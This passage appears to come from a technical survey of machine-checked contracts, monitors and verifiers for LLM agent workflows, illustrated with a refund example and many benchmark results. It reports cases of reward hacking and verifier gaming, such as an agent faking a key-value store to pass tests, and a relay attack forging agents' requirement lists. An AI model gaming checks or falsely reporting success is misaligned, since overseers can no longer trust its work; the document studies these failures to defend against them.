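A rule such as "keep a professional tone" needs more leeway than a payment limit. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard constraints, which an agent must never violate, from soft ones, which it may violate briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if, in sessions that start with all preconditions true,

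P(no hard constraint fails during the session) ≥ p

P(whenever the share of soft constraints satisfied falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

A step here is a single action of the agent. For example, a refund agent might have ten soft constraints, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. The agent is allowed to break one soft constraint at a time. If it is breaking two after the fifth action, the share of soft constraints that hold is 0.8, and at least nine must hold again by the seventh action. The agent must recover like this from every such lapse in at least 95% of sessions. It must also complete at least 95% of sessions without violating a hard constraint.

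The definition can be lenient. An agent that lapses at every second action and recovers in between satisfies the soft condition with k = 1. With p = 0.95, one session in twenty may break a hard limit. That is too many for payments, so a payment limit still needs a check that blocks any call that would break it. The value of p describes how often an agent complies, and a developer can only estimate it from many sessions.

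Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with the example of an agent that complies at each action with probability 0.99. Over 100 actions, the chance of no violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The calculation assumes that violations are independent of each other and of whether the repair works. The second figure, unlike the first, counts a repaired violation as a success. That is reasonable when the agent apologizes for a rude sentence, but not when it sends money to the wrong account.

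The paper's main theorem concerns drift, a gradual departure from the contracted behaviour. Bhardwaj measures it with a score D between 0 and 1, which combines the share of constraints that fail with how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from that of a compliant session. The theorem models its change over time as

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γD is the correction from the contract, which grows with the drift, and σ dW is random noise. On average the drift stops changing when the two forces balance, at α = γD, so it settles around

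D* = α/γ

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, for example, average drift settles at 0.2. The noise keeps moving it around that level, and the theorem limits the chance of a large excess:

P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)

If σ is 0.02, the chance of finding the drift above 0.3 is at most e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

These bounds follow from the equation, so they apply to an agent only as far as the equation describes it. The equation assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant, that correction is proportional to drift, and that the noise is Gaussian and independent from moment to moment. An agent that misreads one message and changes its whole plan doesn't fit these assumptions. The two bounds also hold only once the process has had time to settle. The condition γ > α, which Bhardwaj emphasizes, guarantees only that average drift is below 1, and the drift score can't exceed 1 anyway. A useful bound needs γ to be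 several times α, and even then an agent with low average drift could make a disastrous payment.

In 1,980 sessions with seven models, Bhardwaj measured drift below 0.27 and compliance with hard constraints between 88% and 100%. Recovery succeeded in 17% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. He et al. later compared Bhardwaj's method with Soteria. On the airline tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 64% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini, but fell from 58% to 52% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Because a competing team set up this test, it may not show Bhardwaj's method at its best.

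Bhardwaj also extends Hoare's sequencing rule to probabilities. A chain of agents succeeds with a probability of at least the product of each agent's probability of satisfying its contract and each handoff's probability of success. For five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, this lower bound is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 71%. The bound assumes that, given a compliant handoff, an agent's success doesn't depend on the previous agent's internal work.

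Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption in 18,000 runs of a two-agent handoff on retail and financial tasks scored by ordinary code. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between the agents' failures, but choosing that model from another vendor made no significant further difference.

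The first paper warned that multiplying the success rates of agents that share a model would overestimate how often they all succeed. The second paper corrects this: when two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, they also tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the product underestimates how often both succeed. Shared failures are a problem when one agent is used to catch another's mistakes. If two agents each fail on 40% of tasks independently, both fail on 16%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.9, both fail on about 38%, and the second agent adds almost no protection.

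### What a handoff should record

A monitor can only test what a step passes on. In the refund example, step A's list of returned items looks the same whether the warehouse scanned the parcel or the model guessed from the customer's message.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes contracts that cover the required evidence and the acceptable outcomes, among other things. Each handoff separates verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence. For the refund, the record might be:

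```
verified facts      the order has items 1, 2 and 3 at 40 euros each
                    (source: order database)
hypotheses          the customer returned item 2
                    (source: customer's message)
known limitations   warehouse scan not available, lookup timed out
allowed actions     read orders, propose a refund
decision owner      refunds team
```

Step B may not treat the return as a fact until it has independent evidence, and it may not conclude from the failed lookup that no parcel arrived. Song gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses: resolved, empty match (the search worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. An empty match proves that something is absent only if the source covers every case. For example, a warehouse database updated once a day can't show that a parcel didn't arrive this morning.

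If required evidence is missing, the step must abstain and name what is missing, or escalate to an accountable person. Song distinguishes between abstaining, escalating and asking the customer to clarify an ambiguous request, because they address different problems. The harness also computes the list of allowed actions from the sending agent's permissions and the original caller's authority, so an agent can't grant another agent permissions it doesn't have.

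Code can fairly easily require every fact to cite a lookup and check that the lookup succeeded. Checking whether the lookup supports the fact is harder, and a model could still file a guess under "verified facts" with an irrelevant citation. Song illustrates the method with two case studies but reports no benchmark or controlled experiment, so we don't know how much such records reduce errors.

### Responses to a violation

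When a check fails, the harness has several options, and the systems above use all of them.

| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the action | ContrAgent blocks a refund without approval | The agent gives up on a permitted task |
| Retry | Soteria returns the reason, and the model proposes another call | The model repeats its mistake |
| Repair | ContrAgent redirects a call to a safe alternative | The repair is wrong, or breaks the next step's precondition |
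| Halt | Soteria stops when a tool's result violates its postcondition | The work remains half done |
| Ask a person | Song's method saves the run and waits for approval | Delay, and too many requests for people to review carefully |

Meyer's division of fault helps in choosing between them. When a precondition fails, the model can make a better request, so it makes sense to reject the call and invite a retry. A failed postcondition casts doubt on every later check that relies on the tool's contract, which is why Soteria halts.

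A rejection helps only if the model can determine its next action. ContrAgent's rejection message can name the missing action, such as a policy check before a refund. On the healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes didn't try again after receiving such a message, and its completion rate fell from 90% to 83%.

Repairs also need to be checked. Bhardwaj requires that the result of an agent's recovery mechanism still satisfy the next agent's precondition. If a violation has no prepared repair, the monitor reports the failure and leaves it to a person or to the program that coordinates the agents.

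It makes sense to ask a person when code can't check a condition, but an agent that escalates everything would pass any safety test and do no work. Song therefore counts avoidable abstentions, where the agent had the evidence and authority to act but didn't, and sets a limit on them. An approval should also apply only to a particular action. If someone approves a refund of 40 euros, the harness must not accept that approval for a refund of 120 euros.

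### When the check itself fails

A check can also end without passing or failing. The order database may be unreachable when the harness looks up what the customer paid, or the contract may contain a typing error. A harness that fails open then lets the payment through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had a gate that failed open.

If the system fails closed, a database outage stops every refund, including the correct ones. For a payment, the delay usually does less harm than a wrong transfer. If a check on a soft constraint such as tone cannot run, a shop might reasonably send the message anyway. The developer has to choose explicitly, based on what the action can do, because an error handler that simply continues makes the system fail open.

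Song illustrates failing closed with an agent that approves product reviews. If the agent can't reach the moderation policy, the review stays unpublished and goes to a person, even if the customer presses the agent for its best guess.

Bhardwaj and colleagues add a third label, "unevaluated", to the records. Counting an unevaluated action as compliant would make the agent look more reliable than the evidence supports, and counting it as a violation would make the agent look less reliable. They avoid both errors by excluding these actions from the rate, but the harness still has to decide whether each action may proceed.

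### Checking before an irreversible action

The timing of a check determines what it can prevent. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish pre-action denial, which stops a tool from running, from post-action denial, which lets it run and withholds the result. Withholding the receipt for a payment of 4,000 euros, for example, does not reverse the payment. Some agent frameworks offer only post-action denial at certain points, so a product with "enforcement enabled" in its settings may still be unable to stop some actions before they happen.

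In the refund workflow, the limit on the amount therefore has to be a precondition of step C, tested on the exact arguments of the payment call. Soteria separates proposing a call from carrying it out, so the monitor can inspect the final arguments before the call runs. A postcondition on the payment can still help detect a faulty payment tool and prevent further losses, but it can't undo the first loss.

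Some conditions depend on the result of the action itself, such as whether the bank accepted the transfer. These are the hardest to handle when no response arrives. If the connection times out, the payment may or may not have happened. Soteria reports an execution error to the model, and if the model then retries the payment, the money could be sent twice. Song's handoff records include an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries. A payment service that supports such keys recognizes the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay again.

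## Which shortcuts does a machine-checked contract rule out?

Schemas, monitors and postconditions all sort a step's possible outputs into two groups, those that may continue and those that may not. For a given input x, let A be the set of outputs that the contract accepts, and let I be the set that its author intended it to accept. Any output then has one of four fates:

| | Intended (in I) | Not intended (outside I) |
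|---|---|---|
| Accepted (in A) | A correct result goes through | An error or shortcut passes unnoticed |
| Rejected (outside A) | False alarm | The check stops an error or shortcut |

A machine-checked contract stops every output that breaks its conditions, whether the agent guessed, misread the input or tried to deceive someone. It rules out no other shortcuts, because the check can't tell a correct output from a wrong one when both meet the conditions.

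Only A exists in writing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of how coding agents fail, points out that intent has no authoritative record, since any statement of it is only another list of requirements. People also discover parts of their intent late. For example, a manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid the first four-figure one.

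### One wrong refund, four contracts

Suppose step B returns 120 euros, the price of all three items, when the customer is owed 40 for one.

| Postcondition for step B | Verdict on 120 euros |
|---|---|
| The amount is a number | Accept |
| The amount is above 0 and at most the order total | Accept |
| The amount equals the summed prices of the items step A listed | Reject if A listed one item, accept if A listed all three |
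| The same, and the warehouse scanned every listed item | Reject, unless the warehouse scanned all three |

The third contract catches any mistake that step B makes by itself, but not a mistake in step A's reading of the message, which is the only judgement left to a model. If step A took "I'm sending back my order" to mean all three items, the sum is 120, so the contract accepts the wrong refund and would reject the correct one.

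The fourth contract checks that reading against something the model didn't produce. A warehouse worker can still scan the wrong parcel, but a false list from step A is no longer enough to trigger the 120-euro payment.

### The price of a stricter contract

Adding a condition to a postcondition can only remove outputs from A. If A′ is the set that remains, then

A′ \ I ⊆ A \ I  and  I \ A ⊆ I \ A′

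where the backslash means "without". The first part says that the stricter contract lets through no wrong output that the old one stopped. The second says that every false alarm under the old contract is still one under the new contract, and there may be more. A condition costs nothing in false alarms if every intended output satisfies it.

The rule about summed prices can reject a correct refund. Suppose the customer returns the item without its charger and agrees to a deduction of 5 euros. The correct refund is then 35 euros, but the contract rejects it. The contract's author could allow a lower amount whenever the order has a recorded deduction. But if the model can record deductions itself, it can then make any amount up to 40 euros pass the check.

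False alarms can be common even where answers are exact. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites an audit of software that marks mathematics answers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, which should all have been accepted. The four configurations they tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

### The cheapest accepted output

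Let c(y) be the effort that an output y costs, for instance in tokens, tool calls or difficult reasoning. An agent that seeks only acceptance will return

y* = the y in A with the lowest c(y)

This is the intended result only if no wrong output in A takes less work to produce. If the contract only requires a refund of "at most the order total", the refund agent can return 120 after one lookup, whereas finding the right amount requires working out what the customer sent back.

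Krentsel and colleagues report on an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names. The agent made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on request instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a store must keep the values its users supply. Formal specifications can have the same gap. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned full reward by returning a helper function that already computed the answer.

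*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces this pattern to a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort towards the tasks that are measured.

A model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Many recent models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides which answers are rewarded. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models on puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer labelled each example correctly, so a list of the individual labels also passed. Models trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5, often gave such a list, while models without that training, such as GPT-4.5, did not. In controlled training runs, using this verifier produced the shortcut,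 and using a stricter one that also required the answer to hold for a logically equivalent puzzle eliminated it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this kind of training mathematically. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The reward depends only on p, but the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward improves and correct outputs fall from 54% to 48%. In general, correctness falls during training whenever

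p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

that is, whenever the shift towards wrong accepted outputs outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier raises no false alarms. They also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem, because the verdicts would be the same if every accepted output were correct. Finding the wrong ones takes outside information, such as a person who audits some of the accepted outputs.

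A retry loop also selects for replies that pass the check, even though the model learns nothing. Suppose 50% of a model's replies are correct and accepted, 10% are wrong and accepted, and 40% are wrong and rejected. With a single attempt, 10% of tasks end in an undetected error. If the harness retries until it accepts a reply, and the attempts are independent, that rises to 10/60, or about 17%. The loop is still worth having because it raises correct results from 50% to about 83%, but some tasks that would have failed visibly now end in an undetected error.

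### Conditions for the guarantee

So far the check itself has been perfect. In practice, a contract stops everything outside A only under three conditions.

**Code can decide the property.** A program can test whether an item number is on the order, but not whether the customer meant that item. *DATUM* (2026), a system that checks reasoning about places and directions, requires each statement to quote the exact words it came from and each number to appear in the quotation, so a figure can't change between the text and the typed data. But these contracts "check form, not meaning", so a correctly quoted statement may still contain an invented place name.

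**The evidence comes from a source the agent can't write to.** To confirm a refund, for example, the check reads the payment service's own record instead of the agent's message "refund sent". The source must also record the outcome being checked. Command-line programs return status 0 to report success, and a harness might treat that as proof. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask the user a question first, but closed the input so that nobody could answer. In 18 cases, or 11.5%, the program returned status 0 without doing what was requested. One command for deleting unused containers, for instance, deleted nothing, which a postcondition could catch by checking whether the containers were still there. A postcondition that checks only the status would accept all 18. Yang and colleagues also built a tool that keeps the input open and shows the agent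 what a program is waiting for. Across five models, it reduced false claims of success from 34 to 9.

**The agent can't change the checker.** *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, rebuilds each program from the agent's source code instead of using any already built version in the workspace. It runs the agent's code under an account that can't write to the score file or read the expected outputs, and it stops the agent's processes before computing the score.

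The contract needs the same protection as the program that checks it, especially if it travels with the data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Signed but Not Safe*, 2026) studied a chain of agents choosing settings for made-up business requests. The first model read the request and listed each mandatory requirement as a quotation plus a condition that code could test. Other models worked from the list, and code checked their final decision against it. In one attack, a relay between the agents altered a requirement, for example by relaxing a limit. In 79.2% of 48 runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the system then carried out a decision that violated the original request, because the code checked the decision against the forged condition.

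A digital signature, which exposes any later change to the list, reduced this to zero. The work still didn't get done in 97.9% of the runs, because the system stopped without a decision.

A signature also preserves any mistakes already in the list. With signed lists and no attacker, the system using Qwen3-8B carried out a violating decision in 14.6% of runs. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list, there were no violations. Adding one hostile line before the list was signed raised the rate to 37.5%. On two other small models, the same change raised it from 11.1% to 63.9% and from 16.7% to 97.2%. The researchers then designed a stricter gate for the lists, which blocked all of these attacks in a replay of the recorded runs but refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests on the three models. These results are a best case, because the gate's word lists came from the attack templates.

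In the same experiment, when there was no attacker, Qwen3-8B made a violating decision in 56.2% of runs with a plain, unchecked JSON handoff and in 14.6% with the signed list. It decided correctly in 43.8% of runs either way, so the check turned some wrong decisions into refusals without producing more correct ones. The other two models rarely broke a requirement with plain JSON and did slightly worse with signed lists. Violations rose from one to four in 36 tasks for one model and from three to six for the other. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but they show no benefit from the contract when there was no attacker.

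Second, code checked decisions more accurately than a language model did. Of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7%, while the model, given the same list and decisions, flagged 59.0%. The model also raised far more false alarms.

### The excluded shortcuts

Under these conditions, a contract can exclude the following shortcuts. The last column gives an output that the same check would still accept.

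| Shortcut | In the refund workflow | Check | Still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step | Paying without looking up the warehouse scan | The harness's record of calls contains the lookup | A lookup whose result the model ignores |
| Leaving out a deliverable | Paying but never sending the customer a confirmation | Every item on a fixed list of duties has a matching record | A confirmation with a misleading text |
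| Naming a tool or record that doesn't exist | Refunding item 7 of a three-item order | The name appears in the tool list or database | The wrong one of the three items |
| Altering a protected value | Replacing the customer's account number | The value equals a stored copy that the agent can't edit | A number that was wrong when the shop stored it |
| Exceeding a limit | Refunding 4,000 euros | A comparison with the order total | A refund of 120 euros |
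| Reporting an action that left no receipt | Writing "refund sent" when no transfer took place | The payment service has a transfer with this order's number | A transfer of the wrong amount |

The harness can combine some of these checks. If it also reads the amount from the payment service's record, a transfer of the wrong amount fails the check whenever the contract specifies the correct amount.

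### Catching work that the agent never proposes

A missing deliverable is the hardest of these shortcuts to catch in time. A monitor that examines each call can reject a wrong one, but it has nothing to examine when the agent omits a call. A check at the end of the task would catch the omission, but by then the agent may have taken irreversible steps.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, address this for tasks that a cheap model begins and a stronger model finishes. In their example, a user wants to pay an invoice and send the receipt to someone. The first model has paid the invoice the user confirmed, and then hands over. The second model must not pay again, switch to another invoice or declare the task finished. The system proceeds in four stages:

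1. Before the second model proposes anything, the system writes a contract from the user's request, the work so far and the receipts from the tools. It lists what is already settled and what remains to be done, and nobody can change it afterwards.
2. The second model plans all of the remaining work, on an isolated copy of the environment where one is available.
3. Code compares the whole plan with the contract. If the plan contains no step that sends the receipt, that duty has nothing to cover it, and the code rejects the plan.
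4. The plan runs on the live system. A duty counts as done only when the live system returns a matching receipt, so success on the copy proves nothing.

Deng and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini starting each task and GPT-5.5 taking over. When GPT-5.5 simply took over, average success was 58.9%. Giving it the contract raised success to 62.1%, making it plan all the remaining work raised it to 65.4%, and checking the plan before execution raised it to 70.8%. GPT-5.5 working alone from the start reached 69.6% at about three times the cost.

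The system intervened 124 times, always before the first live write (an action that changes real data). This is largely because the design gives the second model no write access until its plan has passed. The system put the work on hold in 81 cases and rejected a plan in 43. Of the rejected plans, 25 left a duty uncovered, 10 had faulty dependencies between steps, and 8 used values that the record didn't support. In an audit, two of the 43 rejections were judged unnecessary.

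The contracts themselves were less complete, listing 62 of the 68 lasting changes to data that users' requests required in the audited tasks. The requests only implied the other six changes, without naming the record concerned. Later checks blocked four of these cases. In the other two, the system reported the task as finished with work still missing, because every duty in the contract had a receipt and so no check failed.

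Deng and colleagues' formal guarantee has the same limit. They prove that a completed run satisfies the contract if the checks are sound and the receipts are valid. But the run satisfies the user's request only if the contract captured every duty in that request.

### Handoff errors that code can catch

For a rough idea of how many ordinary errors such contracts could stop, one can look at what goes wrong at handoffs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems and sorted the errors in messages between agents into four kinds. Each kind includes some errors that code can detect and others that it can't:

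| Kind of error | Share | Code can detect | Code would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong value or structure | 36.8% | Broken JSON, an impossible magnitude | A plausible but wrong number |
| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1% | An empty required field, a placeholder | An exception nobody thought to mention |
| Referential drift: a name that changes its meaning | 27.3% | An identifier with no matching record | One person's figure used for another's |
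| Capability gap: an agent unsuited to the step | 6.8% | Prose where the next step needs a number, a missing tool | A number that answers a different question |

The shares therefore can't be added up into a percentage of errors that a contract would catch.

Machine-checked contracts are most promising for data gaps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot for flights to a conference. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong city. With a typed form, the empty airport field would have stopped the booking until somebody asked the contractor. This works as long as the chatbot leaves the field empty when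 it doesn't know the airport.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message and can ask one of the agents a short question. It raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points when added to four existing multi-agent systems. When AgentAsk asked about a problem, one question resolved 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted signals, but only 58.3% of drifting references and 49.5% of capability gaps.

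One of their corrupted signals involves a 120-page book. A student reads a third of it on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday, which leaves 60 pages. An agent instead took a quarter of the whole book for Tuesday and passed on 50. A contract that requires a whole, positive number below 120 would accept both answers. To reject 50, code would have to solve the problem itself, and someone would first have to specify that Tuesday's quarter is of the remaining pages.

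## Which errors pass through well-typed outputs?

The answer of 50 pages in the book problem has the right type and a plausible size, but it is wrong. An output with the right form but the wrong content contains a semantic error. Ray calls the share of such replies the "wrong-valid-schema rate". The table sorts semantic errors into six kinds, and one output can contain several.

| Error | In the refund workflow | Information a check would need |
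|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Step B returns 120 euros when the customer is owed 40 | The right value, or a rule that every right value obeys |
| Wrong record | The refund goes to the same customer's other order | Every record that fits the description |
| Wrong scope | A deduction for one missing charger reduces the refund for all three items | Which items the customer's words cover |
| Dropped constraint | Step A leaves out "don't refund my old card" | The constraint, from a source other than step A's output |
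| Unsupported claim | "The warehouse has the parcel", after a lookup that found nothing | The evidence, and whether it supports the claim |
| Wrong decision to go ahead | Step C pays for an item that the shop sold as non-returnable | The conditions for stopping, and the current facts |

A richer contract can stop some of these errors if the harness gets the information in the last column from a source other than the output being tested. Comparing parts of an output with each other seems to achieve little, since a model that has misread an order can still count the items it lists. Verma's schemas included four such checks, including one that compared a stated count with the length of a list, and none of the 1,126 failed replies had a mismatch of this kind as its main fault.

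### Three hundred restaurant orders

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured how often valid outputs contain semantic errors. Li's benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 short restaurant orders, 30 of each of ten types. For each order, the model returns a JSON object with a decision (accept, ask for clarification, or reject for safety), the dishes, and the customer's constraints, such as an allergy. The menu has seven items, each with its sizes, allergens and permitted changes. The model should not accept 120 of the orders, because they conflict with an allergy or a diet, or ask for a dish or an addition that the restaurant doesn't offer.

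Four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls. Li counted a reply as correct only if the decision, dishes, quantities, sizes, changes and constraints all matched a hand-coded reference answer.

| Model | Schema | Fitted the schema | Entirely right | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
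| GPT-OSS 120B | In the prompt | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | In the prompt | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | In the prompt | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | In the prompt | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| | Enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that the restaurant must not prepare as written. The percentages in the last column are shares of all 300 orders, so they understate how often Gemma accepted orders it should have stopped. Its 41.7% represents 125 orders, and Li's counts by type imply that at least 117 of them were among the 120 it should have stopped. Any others were safe only without a certain ingredient, which Gemma had failed to remove.

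Ordinary code could reject many of these invalid orders. Qwen3 accepted an order for a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu doesn't list as an addition. A schema that listed the permitted additions for each dish would exclude this error, although Li gives it as an example of one that a schema can't exclude. With that schema, the model might still leave out the pineapple without telling the customer, when it should have asked.

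Qwen3 also accepted "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries". Allergy errors are harder to check because code can compare a dish's allergens with the customer's allergies only if the model has recorded those allergies correctly. With the schema enforced, 4.7% of all replies misrecorded the allergens. A check that relied on those replies would use the wrong list, so a restaurant would need a second source, such as a customer profile or a direct question. Li recommends asking the customer whenever a safety check fails, rather than letting software repair the order.

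### Two vegan bowls

One of the orders reads "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado". In simplified form, the reference answer and Qwen3's reply under the enforced schema were:

```
reference       1 × vegan bowl, add avocado
                1 × vegan bowl

Qwen3           2 × vegan bowl, add avocado
```

Qwen3's reply passes every check that code can make without consulting the sentence. The quantity is a whole number, the dish is on the menu, avocado is a permitted addition, the food is vegan, and there are two bowls. But the model applied "with avocado" to both bowls, which is a scope error.

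To reject the reply, a check would need the number of bowls that should have avocado, which only the customer's sentence contains. A second model could reread the sentence, though it may make the same mistake. The restaurant could also read the order back to the customer, who knows the answer. Requiring a separate entry for each bowl in the schema might help too, because the model would have to decide twice whether to add avocado, although it could still add it both times. With the schema enforced, Qwen3 got 7% of the orders of this type right, and GPT-OSS got 70%.

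OrderBench is a narrow test. The orders are synthetic single messages, the menu is tiny, and Li used one prompt with open models that were far from the strongest available. The scoring is also strict. GPT-OSS, the strongest model tested, failed 56 orders with the schema enforced. Of those, 19 conflicted with a diet, and the model accepted none of them. Nearly all 19 were scored as failures because the model left dishes in the order or recorded the constraints differently from the reference. About a third of its failures would therefore not have led to a wrong meal.

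### Wrong values in valid records

Extracting data from documents is a more common task than taking orders, and Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on it. The models answered questions about 5,000 texts from Wikipedia, 209 scanned or printed documents and 115 meetings. They received everything as text, including transcripts of the meetings, so the test did not depend on their ability to read images or understand speech. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of failure:

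| Failure | Result on the 5,000 texts | Does validation against the schema stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure: the reply isn't valid JSON | Under 2% of replies for 19 of the 21 models | Yes |
| Schema violation: a required field is missing or in the wrong place | The median model fitted the schema in 97.5% of replies | Yes |
| Value error: the content is wrong | 17% to 31% of values, depending on the model | No |
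| Missing path: the model leaves out a field or list item | Models returned 85.3% to 99.6% of the expected fields | Only if the schema requires it |
| Type mismatch: the number 42 appears as text | 85.8% to 99.97% of values had the right type | Yes |

Singh and colleagues report that 17% to 31% of values were wrong for models that fitted the schema in over 97% of replies. In their results, the range for those models is 17% to 25%. The 31% comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which fitted the schema in only 85.8% of replies, and the scorer counts every value in an invalid reply as wrong. GPT-5.4 is a clearer example of errors in valid replies, because it fitted the schema in 99.97% of replies and 17.5% of its values still did not match the reference.

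Some of these mismatches are not real errors. The scorer requires an exact match, so it marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American", and it penalizes a correct list in a different order. Other mismatches would mislead anyone who used the data. In one meeting, the speakers described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". The best models matched 67.2% of values on the scanned and printed documents but only 23.7% on the meetings, where transcripts are long and answers are easy to phrase in several ways. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could, which may have lowered the scores.

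The rate of semantic errors depends heavily on the task. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, on five business tasks. Automatic scorers flagged possible but unconfirmed errors in 642 of 1,194 schema-valid replies for data extraction and 370 of 609 for questions about company policy, but only 9 of 737 for report summaries.

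In a smaller test, Shapiro and colleagues added task-specific checks. The average score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on routing support requests, and stayed the same on database queries.

### Results for models of late 2026

Stronger models get far more values right, but their output for documents with many fields still often contains an error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *ExtractBench Pro* that many extraction systems now score above 95% on most older benchmarks, so the team generated 100 harder documents, with an average of over 1,400 values each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% on individual values and extracted 61 documents without any error, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and extracted 59 without any error.

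Missing one rule can make hundreds of values wrong. An investment report in the collection contains an original table of holdings and several amendments. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all earlier tables. The correct value of one holding is therefore 164,865, from a table on page 32, rather than the original 181,170 on page 5. An agent that overlooks the last restatement and uses the original table gets 308 of the 3,986 fields wrong.

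All of those wrong values appear in the report, so a check that looks for each number in the source would pass them. Code could select the right table if it had the order and type of the amendments as data. But someone would first have to turn the note on page 2 into a rule, and the next document has different rules.

These results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues kept documents that few or none of their trial systems could extract perfectly, and they ran each system only once per document. They also work for a company that sells one of the tested products.

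### Catching a wrong value without knowing the right one

Some wrong values come from a tool, and the model repeats them. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research databases and found that 11 mishandle at least one plausible mistake in a request without reporting an error. For instance, if a filter's name is misspelled, the database may ignore the filter and return a count that is much too large.

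A harness can detect this without knowing the true count. For any two conditions A and B,

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 150 human tissue samples, 60 of them from the liver. The agent queries the database for human liver samples, but the database ignores the organ condition and returns all 150. The harness then searches for human samples that are not from the liver, and again gets 150. The two counts should add up to 150, but they add up to 300, so at least one of them must be wrong. A working database would have returned 60 and 90.

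Dip and colleagues injected such faults into a test catalogue. Without a check, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. When the harness only warned the model that a result had failed the check, 70.1% were still wrong. When the harness withheld the result, the rate fell to 1.7%. On three GPT-5.6 models, withholding lowered the wrong-answer rate from 70.2% to 0.5%. The agents mostly avoided the wrong answer by saying that they couldn't determine the count, so the check rarely led to a right one. The check also misses any fault that preserves the equation. For example, if the database left the same tenth of its records out of every count, the sums would still agree.

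### The wrong record

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the company has several people of that name. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with four methods that required them to act, they used the right tool on the wrong person, document or event in 24% to 26% of runs.

The proposed remedy is a precondition on the choice of record. The harness collects every record that could fit the description and gives each a score s between 0 and 1. The action may proceed only if the best candidate scores high enough and is clearly ahead of the runner-up:

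s(best) > τ  and  s(best) − s(second) > δ

Suppose Alex Chen scores 0.62 and Alex Kumar 0.58. If the top score must lead by at least δ = 0.2, the agent doesn't send the email and asks which Alex the user meant. Code can compare the scores, but assigning them takes judgement. In the experiment, the models made that judgement themselves, following structured prompts.

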